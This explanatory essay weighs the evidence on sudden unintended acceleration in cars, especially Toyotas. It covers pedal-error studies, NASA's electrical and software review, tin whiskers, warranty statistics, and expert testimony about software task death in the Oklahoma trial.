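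A separate search for surges at start-up found only 39. None of the drivers blamed themselves, and 24 said the accelerator or throttle had malfunctioned. Schmidt and Young count all 39 as pedal errors, mainly because the searches of the 1980s had found no defect that could explain such accidents. They also suggest that the errors people admit may differ psychologically from those they deny, and may be easier for the brain to notice. If so, the 3,740 crashes show that pedal errors are common and happen to calm drivers, but they are weak evidence about drivers who deny making one. Schmidt worked as a consultant to the car industry, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the article's listed affiliations include Exponent, a consulting firm.

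NHTSA commissioned its own study, *Pedal Application Errors* (2012). The researchers reviewed the scientific literature, collected 899 crashes from ten years of news reports, consulted specialists who retrain drivers after illness or injury, and found 2,411 crashes in North Carolina's records from 2004 to 2008. NHTSA (2012) summarized the findings:

- **Age.** Drivers under 20 had about five times as many pedal-error crashes as their share of licenses would suggest, and so did drivers of 85 and over. Drivers from 35 to 59 had about half their share.
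- **Sex.** Women were driving in nearly two-thirds of the crashes, but in only 44 percent of crashes of all kinds.
- **Place.** In North Carolina, 57 percent happened in parking lots or driveways. In the news reports it was 77 percent.
- **Maneuver.** Most often the driver was going straight ahead (39 percent), parking (25 percent) or backing up (11 percent).

Schmidt and Young had classed only 7.5 percent of their crashes as parking accidents. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions, since they admitted that some cars they counted as "driving" were heading for a parking space. The national total is even less certain. *Pedal Application Errors* estimates 15 crashes a month and says this may be too low, which it must be, since North Carolina alone averaged 40 a month. NHTSA has since used a figure of 16,000 a year.

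Safety Research & Strategies (2012) objected that the study mostly gave raw numbers instead of rates, which is a fair criticism of the figures on sex. Women may do more of their driving in parking lots, as NHTSA suggested, or may fit less well behind the wheel because they are shorter on average. The age figures do allow for the number of licensed drivers, but teenagers have more crashes of every kind, which explains some of their excess in pedal-error crashes.

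*Validation and Clinical Application of a Developed Pedal Coordination Assessment Device* (2025) measured how well people could hold a pedal in a set position. Older adults did worse than younger ones. Those who took longer to hold the pedal steady for five seconds had more accidents in a driving simulator and more sudden accelerations on the road. Scores on the pedal test were unrelated to general tests of physical or mental function, so an ordinary medical check might miss the problem. The study tested how well people controlled a pedal, not whether they pressed the wrong one.

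### What the account predicts

If pedal errors caused most low-speed surges, the surges should begin when a driver would normally brake and happen mostly in parking spaces and driveways. They should be more common among the youngest and oldest drivers and in cars unfamiliar to the driver. Inspectors should find nothing wrong with the throttle or the brakes, and a recorder should show a pressed accelerator and an untouched brake.

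An electronic fault that appeared only at idle and left no trace could also explain some of this evidence. The two explanations differ most in what they predict about throttle type. If drivers are pressing the wrong pedal, surges should be about as common in cars with a throttle cable as in similar cars with electronic throttle control, since a driver can mistake the pedal in any car. The wrong-pedal theory does not predict a car that runs for miles at highway speed while the driver brakes hard, as the Lexus near San Diego apparently did.

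Experience should reduce pedal errors but not eliminate them. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major accidents, studied such errors in trucks and buses in *Pedal Misapplication in Heavy Vehicles* after a 2005 school bus crash in Liberty, Missouri.

### Pedals, shifters and start buttons

A driver's mistake may still be partly the manufacturer's responsibility. Safety Research & Strategies lists poor pedal placement and the lack of a shift lock as design defects that lead drivers into error. Pollard and Sussman largely agreed about the facts. Of the 17 vehicles whose pedals they measured, every one with a high complaint rate would move when the driver pressed both pedals with one foot, using light to moderate force. The drivers said this felt much like braking. These cars tended to have a soft brake and pedals that were close together and at similar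 heights. A powerful engine gave drivers less time to recover. The Honda Civic had a similar layout without a high complaint rate, perhaps because it was less powerful.

Moving the pedals apart and raising the brake might reduce pedal errors, but it could also slow normal braking, and the best layout may depend on the driver. Collins, Evans and Hughes (2015), in *Driver Brake and Accelerator Controls and Pedal Misapplication Rates in North Carolina*, compared 32 car models, including ten with high rates of pedal error and ten with low rates. No single pedal measurement predicted the rate well, and the best combination explained 48 percent of the differences between models. Adding the drivers' average age and height raised this to 94 percent. In that analysis, a brake set much higher than the accelerator was associated with more errors among older drivers. The 94 percent is probably an overestimate,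 because the study had few models and many possible combinations of variables, and the researchers knew of no other data on which to check it.

Keyless ignition can make any runaway car harder to stop if the driver doesn't know how the button works, though it doesn't cause pedal errors. In 2011 NHTSA said it would consider a rule on these systems and begin research on pedal placement.

In *Self-driving cars and SUA accidents* (2023), the accident investigator Costas Lakafossis argued that shift locks had made pedal errors rare, but that powerful, silent electric cars were bringing them back. (SUA is sudden unintended acceleration.) His point about silent cars fits the Silver Book, which listed engine noise among the cues that help drivers notice a mistake. Lakafossis petitioned NHTSA to recall every Tesla built since 2013, saying that the controls made errors more likely. Part of his complaint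 was one-pedal driving, in which the car slows strongly whenever the driver eases off the accelerator, so the foot seldom needs to move to the brake. NHTSA (2026) denied the petition in March, citing the small number of relevant incidents and data showing that the cars had responded as intended, according to Claims Journal (2026).

### Driver error as the default verdict

Critics object most strongly to how investigators conclude that the driver was at fault. If investigators blame the driver whenever they find no fault in the car, they will count any fault they miss as driver error. Pollard and Sussman accepted that an intermittent electronic failure might leave almost no physical evidence, but they assumed that engineers should be able to reproduce it. An electronics expert quoted by Safety Research & Strategies (2014) says that this test "defines most suspected electronic intermittencies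 out of existence".

The objection has some force, and the electronic throttle strengthens it. Pollard and Sussman dismissed faults in the engine computers of the 1980s partly because those computers did not move the throttle in any car. The computer does move the throttle in a Toyota with ETCS-i, so ruling out electronic faults in such cars requires new tests of the pedal sensors, the module and its software. Yet the National Academies committee noted that NHTSA's defects office still sorted complaints by signs of pedal misapplication taken from the Silver Book, so that it could spend its time on the more likely defects. A new kind of fault with the same signs could be misclassified as pedal misapplication.

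The argument about brakes does survive the change, because Toyota's electronic throttle did not replace the ordinary brakes.

Belt (2025), in *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause*, disputes the report's finding on the Audi, partly because a few drivers or their passengers said they saw the driver's foot on the brake during the surge. A passenger's account is stronger evidence than the driver's, because the passenger has no movement of their own to misremember. But such accounts are few, and a foot overlapping both pedals would also look like a foot on the brake.

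Direct evidence of which pedal the driver pressed is a better answer to the critics. Tesla's cars keep detailed logs, and on December 4, 2026, NHTSA rejected a second petition, which covered about 2.2 million of the cars, according to Claims Journal's *Recall of 2.2 Million Tesla Vehicles Over Acceleration Claims Rejected* (2026). The petition blamed the low-voltage power supply and related electronics, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *查了三年半 还是认为是驾驶员操作失误！美国驳回220万辆特斯拉召回申请* (2026). NHTSA reviewed 336 complaints and 61 crashes. In 38 of the crashes the driver insisted they had braked, but the data contained no braking and in most cases showed the accelerator more than 95 percent down, as 快科技's *车主都说踩了刹车，数据里电门踩到95%* (2026) reported.

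The logs come from the cars' own electronics, so they cannot settle the matter for someone who thinks the pedal sensors were wrong. But if those 38 drivers did not press the wrong pedal, a fault would have had to make the accelerator appear floored and also erase the record of the brake. NHTSA noted that one-pedal driving was a recurring condition before the crashes but did not call it a defect. In eight of the crashes, Tesla's software detected a probable pedal error and limited the power, which kept the car below 40 miles an hour.

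## The case for an electrical fault in the pedal sensors

A fault that made the pedal sensors send the same signals as a pressed pedal would open the throttle and leave no trouble code. It could explain surges that leave no trace and why drivers insist that they never touched the accelerator. It would not explain why the brakes seemed to fail. *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), the main report on NASA's study, states that the engineers found no electrical path from the throttle system that could disable the brakes.

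### Gilbert's demonstration

David Gilbert told Congress in 2010 about experiments showing that a fault of this kind was possible. He and Omar Trinidad had introduced two faults into the pedal's wiring and opened the throttle without triggering a trouble code. In a preliminary report that February, they questioned whether Toyota's modules reliably detected faults in the throttle circuits.

The module uses one pedal signal to set the throttle and the other to check it. With the pedal released, the main signal is about 0.8 volts and the check signal about 1.6. However, the module accepts any pair in which the check signal is between 0.4 and 1.2 volts higher than the main signal. A main signal of 3 volts or more normally opens the throttle fully.

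Gilbert's scenario begins with a weak electrical connection between the two signal wires. The module would detect a direct connection, but one with a resistance of about 200 ohms changes the voltages so little that it can go undetected. The check signal wire then touches the pedal's 5-volt supply. The check signal's voltage jumps, and the connection between the wires raises the main signal to a slightly lower voltage. The module now receives two high voltages that differ by about the expected amount, as it would if the pedal were fully pressed.

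This works with the newer Hall-effect pedals, whose sensors contain an amplifier that holds each voltage steady despite a weak connection. In the older potentiometer pedals, the same connection pulls the two voltages together, and the module usually stores a code. Even in a Hall-effect pedal, the resistance has to fall in a narrow range, which NASA put at 130 to 200 ohms for Denso pedals and 170 to 200 ohms for CTS pedals. If the resistance is lower, the module stores a code during ordinary driving, and if it is higher, the module stores one when the check signal jumps because the main signal lags too far behind.

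Toyota replied in March 2010 that Gilbert had rewired the circuit in a sequence of steps extremely unlikely to occur on the road. It added that Exponent, a consulting firm it had hired, had produced similar results in other manufacturers' cars. Exponent's results suggest that Toyota's design was not unusually weak, but they are little evidence of whether the fault can happen, because other makers' cars could have the same weakness.

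NHTSA and NASA confirmed that the throttle could open in this way, but they considered the risk theoretical. NASA also worked out scenarios in which two faults appear within half a second of each other. If both pedal signals were connected to the 5-volt supply through the right resistances, the throttle could open with any of the three types of Camry pedal, including the potentiometer type. The main signal's connection would need a resistance of 36 to 200 ohms, and the check signal's no more than about 34 ohms. Both connections would also have to disappear within half a second of each other to avoid leaving a fault code.

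### How NASA tested the hardware

NASA's engineers assumed that the electronics had a flaw and tried to find it. They used fault trees and fishbone diagrams, set out in an appendix, to break down failures of the throttle, pedal, cruise control, idle speed, power supply and other functions into possible causes. They then introduced broken wires, extra resistance and short circuits on bench simulators and in cars. They concentrated on faults that could open the throttle without storing a fault code.

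| Fault | Effect on the throttle | Trouble code |
|---|---|---|
| Extra resistance in the throttle sensors' power supply | Opens about 3 degrees | None below about 40 ohms |
| Extra resistance in the throttle sensors' return wire, which then disappears | Opens about 1 degree | May be absent |
| Coolant sensor that reads far too cold | Opens up to 4.2 degrees | Eventually |
| Extra resistance in both of the pedal's supply wires, which then disappears | Opens up to 10 degrees, until the next start | None in a narrow range |
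| Connection between the two signals in a potentiometer pedal | Jumps when the driver presses slowly | Depends on when the fault appears |
| Two faults that imitate a pressed pedal | Can open fully | None |

The single faults that opened the throttle by less than 5 degrees could cause a fast idle or a mild surge, which may explain some minor complaints. NHTSA found that about 8.5 pounds of force on the brake, roughly what drivers use at a stop, would hold a Camry still against them. A surge that small cannot send a car through a wall by itself, but it could startle a driver into pressing the wrong pedal, as Pollard and Sussman suggested for the Audi.

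NASA's engineers could not observe signals inside the module, and they excluded timing faults in its circuits from the study. They did not investigate shorts between the throttle sensors and unrelated wires elsewhere in the car, although similar shorts occur in aerospace connectors. They also had no Toyota that surged repeatedly on its own, so they decided that tracing a manufacturing fault was not feasible and studied the design instead.

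### Electromagnetic interference

Stray electrical signals are an obvious possible cause because they can come and go without damaging anything. Carmakers typically certify cars in radio fields of about 30 volts per meter, and NASA exposed its six test Camrys to 100 to 250 volts per meter. Some engines slowed or stalled, warning lamps came on and one car's control module failed, but no throttle opened.

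The engineers also fed interference directly into the wiring, and this time one engine raced. In a 2007 Camry, they separated the two pedal signal wires from their bundle and injected a 2-volt signal into both. When the signal was at 500 cycles a second, the engine reached 5,000 revolutions a minute and the module stored no fault code. The engine returned to normal when the signal stopped.

The test showed that interference can imitate a pressed pedal if it is strong enough and reaches both wires. The module drives the throttle motor with pulses at the same rate as the test interference, 500 a second, which makes the result more relevant. But when the engineers measured noise from the car's own equipment on the pedal and throttle signals, it stayed below 0.2 volts, at most a tenth of the test level. They concluded that nothing in ordinary use would reproduce the test. They did not examine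 add-ons such as remote starters, which could introduce other sources of noise.

### Tin whiskers

The best physical evidence for an electrical fault came from an owner who had complained about a 2002 Toyota and kept the defective pedal. Almost no current should pass between a pedal's two signals, but engineers measured a resistance of only about 248 ohms between them. The resistance had fallen from around 3.5 million ohms as they handled the pedal, so a mechanic might have found nothing on another day.

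When they took the pedal apart, they found a tin whisker 1.9 millimeters long connecting the two signals' terminals. Another whisker, 1.5 millimeters long, was growing from a 5-volt terminal next to the check signal's terminal, but had not touched anything. If it had, the pedal would have contained both faults in Gilbert's demonstration. NASA calculated that the current between the two signals was too small to melt the whisker connecting them, so the connection would probably have lasted.

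The engineers then reproduced the 248-ohm connection in a 2005 Camry. The result depended on when the fault appeared:

- If it appeared while the car was moving, the module stored a code and went into limp-home mode, as designed.
- After the driver switched the car off and on again, the code and the warning lamp remained but the protection became unreliable. If the driver pressed the accelerator slowly, the car responded with a jerk and could reach full throttle, and the brake no longer closed the throttle. A quick press brought back the limit on power.
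- If the fault appeared while the car was off and the driver started it with the accelerator partly pressed, the module stored no code at all.
- If a mechanic cleared the codes or disconnected the battery, they did not return, but the jerky response did.

In every case the throttle closed when the driver released the accelerator, and the ordinary brakes worked. NHTSA had seen throttle jumps of 10 to 15 degrees. It called Toyota's fail-safe strategy for this fault imperfect but saw no evidence of a real safety risk. It found four complaints of the same behavior, none involving a crash or injury, and all four drivers got a trouble code and a new pedal. Unlike a single violent surge that never happens again, this is a defect that owners notice and report.

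The agency counted four tin-whisker failures, two found by Toyota and two by the government team, though elsewhere it said it had not yet established what caused the short in one of the team's pedals. Whiskers were more common than failures. The engineers inspected five potentiometer pedals and found whiskers in at least three, including one from a salvage yard. Most whiskers are not long enough to cause a fault. NASA cited a sample from a master's thesis in which the median length was about 0.15 millimeters and only about 0.5 percent of whiskers were as long as 2 millimeters.

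The whiskers were found in potentiometer pedals, where the module normally detects a connection between the two signals, so they don't fit Gilbert's scenario. The module may not detect such a connection in a Hall-effect pedal, but whiskers are much less likely to cause one there. The Denso version encases its circuit board in solid plastic, and the CTS version keeps the two signals well apart under an insulating coating, although the coating had some gaps. Neither agency identified anything else that would produce either of the necessary faults in a Hall-effect pedal.

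This does not completely exclude the older cars. The 2005 Camry tests show that the module can miss a connection between the signals in a potentiometer pedal, and NASA warned that a car driven with one pedal fault might be vulnerable to a second. But the owner would probably notice the jerky response before the second fault occurred.

### The near-miss argument

The two agencies also argued that if pairs of faults were opening throttles, many more faults should have narrowly missed the necessary conditions and left a trouble code. NASA listed four conditions: the right resistances, the right wires, the right timing and, for most of the scenarios, a driver who was not pressing the accelerator. If any one was not met, the car would store a code.

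Of all the possible pairs of voltages from the two signals, about 7 percent look like a pedal pressed far enough to open the throttle beyond 35 degrees. About another 7 percent look like a pedal pressed less far, and the remaining 86 percent make the engine computer store a fault code. The wiring lowers the odds further. Six wires run to the pedal. Any one of them can break and any two can touch, which makes 6 + 15 = 21 simple faults. Most of the scenarios require two faults, each of which must be one of the same two out of the 21. If all 21 were equally likely, about one in 110 pairs of faults would meet that requirement.

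Connections between terminals are probably not all equally likely, because neighboring terminals are more likely to touch than distant ones. In the potentiometer pedal, the check signal's terminal sits between the main signal's terminal and a 5-volt terminal, with no insulating coating. This layout makes the connections that Gilbert used more likely. The 7 percent figure is also too low for some cars, because the module accepts a wider range of voltages after a mechanic reconnects the battery or after it has stored a code for mismatched signals.

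The warranty records contained few near misses. Toyota gave NHTSA almost 430,000 repair claims for nearly 16 million vehicles with electronic throttle control. For the 3.4 million Camrys in that group, the agency found 404 claims involving the pedal signals, with 465 trouble codes, or about 12 claims and 14 codes per 100,000 cars. Of these claims, 332 involved a code for two signals that do not match, and only 22 of those came from cars with Hall-effect pedals.

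Suppose that 5 percent of shorts fall in the silent range. The module would detect the other 95 percent and store a code, so there would be about 95 ÷ 5 = 19 detected shorts for each silent one. NASA classed 540 Camry complaints as possible electronic faults with large throttle openings. If silent shorts had caused all 540, there should have been about 540 × 19 = 10,260 detected shorts, but the records contained 404 claims. If those claims were all detected shorts, they imply about 21 silent ones, most of which would never be accompanied by the second fault needed to open the throttle.

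The 5 percent is an assumption, and the argument weakens if a larger share of shorts is silent. At 50 percent, there would be only one detected short for every silent one, and 404 claims would not look so low beside 540 complaints. The silent share matters most for Hall-effect pedals, because few codes from those cars could mean either that they have few faults or that the module fails to detect the faults they have.

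NHTSA also examined data Toyota's field teams had collected after 188 reported incidents in Camrys with Hall-effect pedals. It found neither of the faults in Gilbert's scenario and no relevant trouble codes. If this check were reliable, a lasting fault of this kind would probably cause fewer than 2 percent of such incidents. But NASA noted that a connection between the signals might not show up in the data a technician reads from the module, so the check could have missed some faults.

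The timing of the faults also counts against the pedals. In cars with potentiometer pedals, pedal fault codes became more common with mileage during the first 36,000 miles, as expected if parts were wearing or whiskers growing. Complaints of large surges, however, were most common in the first 10,000 miles. Owners may be quicker to complain about a new car, but a fault that becomes more common with age does not fit the complaints well.

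### Objections to the warranty evidence

The firm Safety Research & Strategies published its own critique of the two agencies and commissioned another from Quality Control Systems Corp., a statistical consultancy. The commissioned paper, *Consumer Complaints and Warranty Repairs in NASA-NHTSA's Toyota Study of Unintended Acceleration* (2011), began as an attempt to repeat the agencies' analysis. But NHTSA refused to release the warranty data and had not kept an exact copy of the complaint data, so the paper became a critique of the method rather than a new count.

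The consultancy Quality Control Systems Corp. objected to NASA's direct comparison of complaints with claims. In the first 36,000 miles there were 305 complaints of large surges but only 249 pedal claims, and NASA treated this as a lack of support for an electronic cause. With 57 fewer complaints, claims would have outnumbered complaints, and the same reasoning would have favored an electronic cause. The consultancy said that the more owners complained, the more the agencies discounted their reports.

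This is a good objection to using the number of complaints as a threshold, but it does not refute the near-miss argument, which requires many times more detected faults than surges. Under the 5 percent assumption, moving 57 complaints from one side of the comparison to the other would hardly matter.

The more serious problem is that nobody knows how many detected faults lead to warranty claims. A fault might store no code, or the owner might never ask for a repair. The warning lamp is the general "check engine" light, which drivers may attribute to an emissions problem or a loose gas cap. An intermittent fault can also disappear before anyone inspects the car. Quality Control Systems Corp. described 29 warranty claims for the 2004 and 2005 Prius, Toyota's hybrid, in which the pedal stopped responding until the driver restarted the car. Toyota had no repair to offer and recovered no parts,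 so similar cases in a Camry might not have appeared among the pedal repairs that NASA counted.

The consultancy also found that the agencies had treated the codes inconsistently. NASA counted some codes that NHTSA had not asked Toyota for, so its count might have been incomplete. NASA left out others that Toyota had supplied, even though mechanics abroad had repaired pedal sensors after finding those codes.

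The result depends on how many detected faults led to warranty claims. If only one in ten did, the 404 claims would represent about 4,000 faults and, on the 5 percent assumption, about 210 silent shorts. For silent shorts to account for all 540 complaints, only about one in 25 detected faults could have led to a claim. That rate seems low for a fault that lights a warning lamp and cuts engine power when repairs are free. It is less implausible for intermittent faults, and the warranty records provide little information about older cars, in which whiskers have had longer to grow.

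*An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (Kane, Liberman and colleagues, 2011), the critique by Safety Research & Strategies' own staff, questioned the source of the warranty figures. NHTSA received the warranty data through Exponent, which Toyota's lawyers had hired to help defend the company against a class action, and the agency's report did not mention this. The data may have been accurate, but outsiders could not check it. According to Quality Control Systems Corp., NHTSA kept the records confidential even though Toyota's lawyer had agreed to release a random sample of up to 1 percent of them.

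Kane and colleagues also argued that the whiskers deserved further study because they seemed to be widespread and because even an unlikely fault can affect thousands of cars in a fleet of millions. They accepted that unintended acceleration was generally rare and had several causes. Their argument about scale justifies further study, but a rare fault can explain only a correspondingly small number of surges.

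The samples were also small. NASA measured the electrical resistances in six cars from owners who had complained, and found none of the connections that the scenarios require. If one complaint in ten came from a lasting fault of this kind and the six cars were typical, the chance of finding no fault in any of them would be 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 percent. The six cars are therefore evidence against a fault behind most complaints, but they can't rule out one behind a small share. The engineers also opened only one Hall-effect pedal of each make, and examined only one control module for whiskers, although the Camry had up to four versions of its circuit board each year.

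### What would settle the matter

The strongest evidence for an electrical cause would be a Toyota that surged repeatedly because of a naturally occurring fault, and NASA said that such a car would justify examining how its parts were made. Without such a car, researchers could measure the resistance between the signals in a large random sample of used pedals, plus extra pedals from cars whose owners had complained. They would need to measure it at the pedal, because the module's data can miss a weak connection. If one pedal in a thousand had a connection in the silent range, they would need to test about 3,000 pedals for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

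Reading the stored fault codes of cars in ordinary use, whether or not their owners had asked for a repair, would show how many detected faults never become claims. That number is needed to judge how well the 404 claims reflect the number of faults. Stored codes can be lost when a mechanic clears them or disconnects the battery, so even this survey would give only a minimum. Releasing the warranty records would let outsiders check the count of claims, including the codes that NASA left out.

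## The case for a software fault, and the Oklahoma verdict

A fault in the engine control module's software could in principle open the throttle even if the pedal, its sensors and its wiring were all sound. According to NASA, such a fault would have to make the main processor open the throttle more than 5 degrees with the accelerator released, while still controlling fuel and spark so that the engine made power, and without leaving a trouble code. The second processor would also have to miss the error. Measuring used pedals could expose an electrical fault, but not a software fault of this kind.

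### NASA's review of the code

NASA's software team studied the four-cylinder 2005 Camry, whose program had more than 280,000 lines of code, from mid-April to mid-August 2010. Toyota kept the code confidential, so the team worked on Toyota's computers at the company's offices in Torrance, California, and at a law firm in San Jose. The team looked for coding mistakes, flawed logic, parts of the program that interfered with one another, and weak protection against faults.

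Static analysis tools read code without running it and flag suspicious passages. One such tool, Coverity, issued 418 warnings, or about 1.4 per thousand lines. NASA considers a rate near or below one per thousand a sign of well-managed development. CodeSonar, which searches more deeply, flagged far more, including 962 possible buffer overruns, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The team reviewed the warnings and found none that led to unintended acceleration.

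Model checking examines every possible sequence of events in a simplified model of a program, so it can find rare combinations that ordinary tests miss. The team modeled the code that reads the pedal, processes the sensor signals and drives the throttle motor. It found some potential problems, but all of them required unrealistic delays, and the team could not tie any of them to unintended acceleration. The team also built simulations of the throttle control and used them to choose faults to test on real cars.

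The timing study examined whether the processor could fall behind, since it has to finish many small jobs every few milliseconds. A statistical model gave a low probability of this. Another tool estimated the longest time that individual functions could take, and each one it could analyze needed less than 10 percent of the time available. But the tool required manual help to analyze any of the chosen functions, and it could not account for functions that interrupt one another.

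### What NASA left unfinished

The tool could not analyze one function because it was recursive, meaning it could call itself through other functions. Recursion makes it hard to predict how much memory a program will need. Toyota told the team that recursion could happen no more than once on any path through the code. When the team traced this function by hand, it found that recursion happened twice, and Toyota's engineers confirmed this. NASA did not analyze the recursion at two other sites in the code.

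The team also ran out of time to finish its most promising method, which was to build a version of the complete program that could run thousands of automatically generated tests, including tests with simulated hardware faults. Work began in mid-July and produced only intermediate results. Toyota had no such test system for the whole program. The team also wanted more tests of how a moving car behaves when its processor restarts.

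NASA worded its result to match these limits. It reported that, with the tools it had used, it had not found software defects that "unilaterally cause" unintended acceleration. It added that cars had become too complex for any reasonable amount of testing to prove their software free of errors, so the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system". However, it judged that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings in drivers' complaints.

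When the U.S. Department of Transportation released the study, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went much further than NASA, saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." Michael Kirsch, who led the NASA team, said in the same announcement only that NASA had found no evidence of one. LaHood treated the failure to find a fault as proof that none existed, an inference NASA had explicitly ruled out. But people who quote only NASA's caveat leave out its other conclusion, that it found no evidence of an electronic cause.

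### How a task could stop

About half a year after NASA's report, lawyers for people suing Toyota hired Michael Barr, an engineer who specializes in embedded software, the kind that runs inside machines (Barr 2013, *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*). He and three colleagues had access to Toyota's code for about 18 months, in a secure room in Maryland. The details of his case come from the slides for his trial testimony, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*.

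The Camry's main processor runs 24 small programs, called tasks. It can execute only one at a time, so an operating system switches between them many times a second. The operating system keeps a record in memory of which tasks are due to run. According to Barr, a change to a single bit of this record can stop one task while the others continue, which he calls task death.

The most important of the 24 tasks was one Barr calls Task X. It read the accelerator pedal and the cruise control and calculated the target angle for the throttle. A separate motor-control task then read that target and moved the throttle to match. If Task X stopped, the motor-control task would keep using the last target. The engine would keep running, and the accelerator would have no effect.

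A fault could also change the target angle stored in memory. Normally this would hardly matter, because Task X recalculated the target every 8 milliseconds and would overwrite a wrong value. If Task X had stopped running, the wrong value would remain, and the motor-control task would respond as if the driver were pressing the pedal.

Memory can change by accident when a hardware fault flips a bit or when a bug makes the program write in the wrong place. Barr reported six kinds of bug in the Camry's code that can cause such misplaced writes. The most concrete is stack overflow. The stack, where running functions keep their temporary data, had 4,096 bytes in the Camry. Toyota told NASA that the program would need at most 1,688 bytes, or 41 percent. Barr calculated a worst case of about 3,850 bytes, or 94 percent. He found that Toyota had left out some 350 functions and the space the operating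 system uses when it switches between tasks.

Neither figure includes recursion, which would have to fit into the remaining 250 bytes or so. Barr's diagram shows the operating system's data next to the stack, so an overflow could damage the record of which tasks to run. NASA noted that the processor had no protected memory and could not detect an overflow directly. Toyota argued that an overflow would eventually make the processor restart, and that this had never happened in testing.

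Barr's calculation shows that the stack could be 94 percent full, which left a much thinner safety margin than Toyota had told NASA. For it to overflow, recursion would still have to use up the last 250 bytes when everything else was using the most memory. Barr's slides describe no overflow observed in a car.

### Why the safeguards might fail

Barr and NASA disagreed about several of the protections in the Camry:

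| Protection | NASA's understanding | Barr's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Spare room on the stack | 59 percent | 6 percent, before recursion |
| Memory that corrects flipped bits | Present | Absent |
| Second copies of critical values | Stored for throttle control | None for the target angle or the record of tasks |
| What resets the watchdog timer | The lowest-priority task | A regular hardware interrupt |
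| Code in the second processor | Not available to NASA | Reviewed |

Barr's account is probably more reliable than NASA's where they differ, because he had the code for longer and NASA's understanding came largely from Toyota. This is only partly true for the second copies. Barr says that NASA believed Toyota always stored them, but NASA's report states that they protected only some of the data. However, the report's executive summary says that they covered the throttle control variables, and Barr found that they did not cover the most important one.

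The watchdog timer restarts the processor unless the software keeps resetting it. NASA thought a low-priority task did the resetting, in which case an overloaded processor would not run that task and the timer would run out. According to Barr, a hardware interrupt did it, and an interrupt can keep resetting the timer after much of the software has stopped. He said the watchdog therefore couldn't detect the death of most tasks and could let an overload last for up to 1.5 seconds. The design NASA described would also have missed the death of Task X alone, because the low-priority task would still have been running. For this fault, the weakness was that neither design checked each task separately. Barr thought the 2005 Prius had a better watchdog.

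All five fail-safe modes that NASA described were part of Task X, as were most of the checks that store trouble codes, so they would stop if it did. The remaining safeguard was the second processor, which did not repeat the main one's calculations and so could not tell that the target angle was wrong. It had a check that compared brake signals and could cut the engine's power when the driver pressed or released the brake. Toyota's expert called this check a designed fail-safe. Barr objected that it worked only after the driver acted, and that in some cases the driver had to take their foot completely off the brake.

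Barr proposed a simple alternative in which the second processor would restart the main one if the driver was braking and the throttle did not close. NASA put a restart at about a tenth of a second, too short for a driver to notice. Barr said the existing chips had room for the extra instructions, so the change would have cost nothing per car.

### Koopman on design, and the coding rules

The plaintiffs' other software expert, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, argued that the throttle system was unsafe regardless of any bugs it contained (District Court of Oklahoma County, *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings*, 2013). He said a safety-critical system should have no single point of failure, meaning no one fault that can cause an accident by itself. Engineers avoid this by using two computers that each read the sensors separately, compare results and shut down if they disagree.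 Koopman said the railroad, aviation and chemical industries do this.

The Camry's two processors shared one converter, which turned the pedal's voltages into numbers. Many of the fail-safes ran on the processor they were supposed to check, and Koopman asked why anyone should trust a computer that has made a mistake to detect it. He pointed out that NASA had called the system a "simplex" design, meaning a single computer with built-in checks, and had taken the term from an engineering paper. In an illustration in that paper, the checks catch 19 faults out of 20.

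Koopman also criticized how Toyota had developed the software. The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) had published guidelines in the mid-1990s that rated systems from 0 to 4 by how much harm a failure could do. Koopman placed the throttle at level 3, where a failure could be expected to kill a few people. At that level the guidelines called for mathematical specifications and thorough checks. Toyota's reviews were informal and covered only some modules. Its supplier Denso wrote the code, and a 2007 Toyota document marked several kinds of software inspection with the words "no knowledge at Toyota". Koopman said Toyota could have followed another standard of similar rigor, but he had seen only narrow rules on how to write code. Toyota's lawyers objected to his relying on ISO 26262, a car-safety standard that took effect in 2011, and the court did not allow it.

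MISRA has a separate set of rules for the C programming language. NASA checked the Camry's code against 35 of them and got more than 7,100 warnings. About 99 percent were about macros, a kind of text shortcut, and are weak evidence on whether the throttle could open. Barr checked the full set and counted more than 80,000 violations. He also found that the code broke at least 32 percent of Toyota's own rules and that Toyota had no system for tracking bugs.

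Other measures are more directly relevant to task death. NASA counted 11,528 shared variables that tasks could change, and found cases in which tasks of different priority used the same variable without the usual protection. One task can then interrupt another halfway through an update and leave a wrong value. Barr considered 67 functions too complex to test, and the one that calculated the throttle angle was more than twice as complex as his cutoff.

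These figures make it more likely that the software had undiscovered bugs, but they do not show how often one would open the throttle. A Toyota engineer named Ishii said in a deposition that all software has bugs and that the issue is whether a bug is important. Koopman's argument does not depend on how often a bug would open the throttle, because he treats any single point of failure as a defect, however rarely it fails. That is a reasonable rule for designers, who can't know the rate in advance, but it does not establish what caused a particular crash.

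### What the vehicle tests showed

Barr relied on tests of 2005 and 2008 Camrys by Loudon, another expert, and Arora, Toyota's software expert, who worked at Exponent. The testers deliberately stopped software tasks and recorded what the cars did.

In one test, the cruise control was set to 68 miles an hour when Task X died. The throttle stayed open and the car passed 90 miles an hour. The unintended acceleration lasted 30 seconds, and no fail-safe acted. In another test, at about 45 miles an hour, the driver was already pressing the brake lightly when the task died. The accelerator no longer affected the speed, and no fail-safe acted for more than 30 seconds, until the driver fully released the brake.

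The death of 15 of the 24 tasks went undetected in at least one test. Eight of those 15 only control the spark in the four cylinders, so losing one would be more likely to weaken the engine than to make it surge. Of the other nine tasks, five made the engine stall or the processor restart when they died, and the death of any of the remaining four, including Task X, triggered a safeguard only if the driver changed the position of a pedal.

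The tests therefore showed what happens after Task X stops, but not that it stops by itself. Barr inferred this from the bugs, the thin stack margin and the unprotected memory. NASA had been unable to show that the software corrupted its own data, although it had less accurate information about the car's protections. Testing every possibility was not feasible, because any combination of the 24 tasks can stop, which gives 2 to the power of 24 (about 16.8 million) combinations, and each task can stop at thousands of different moments.

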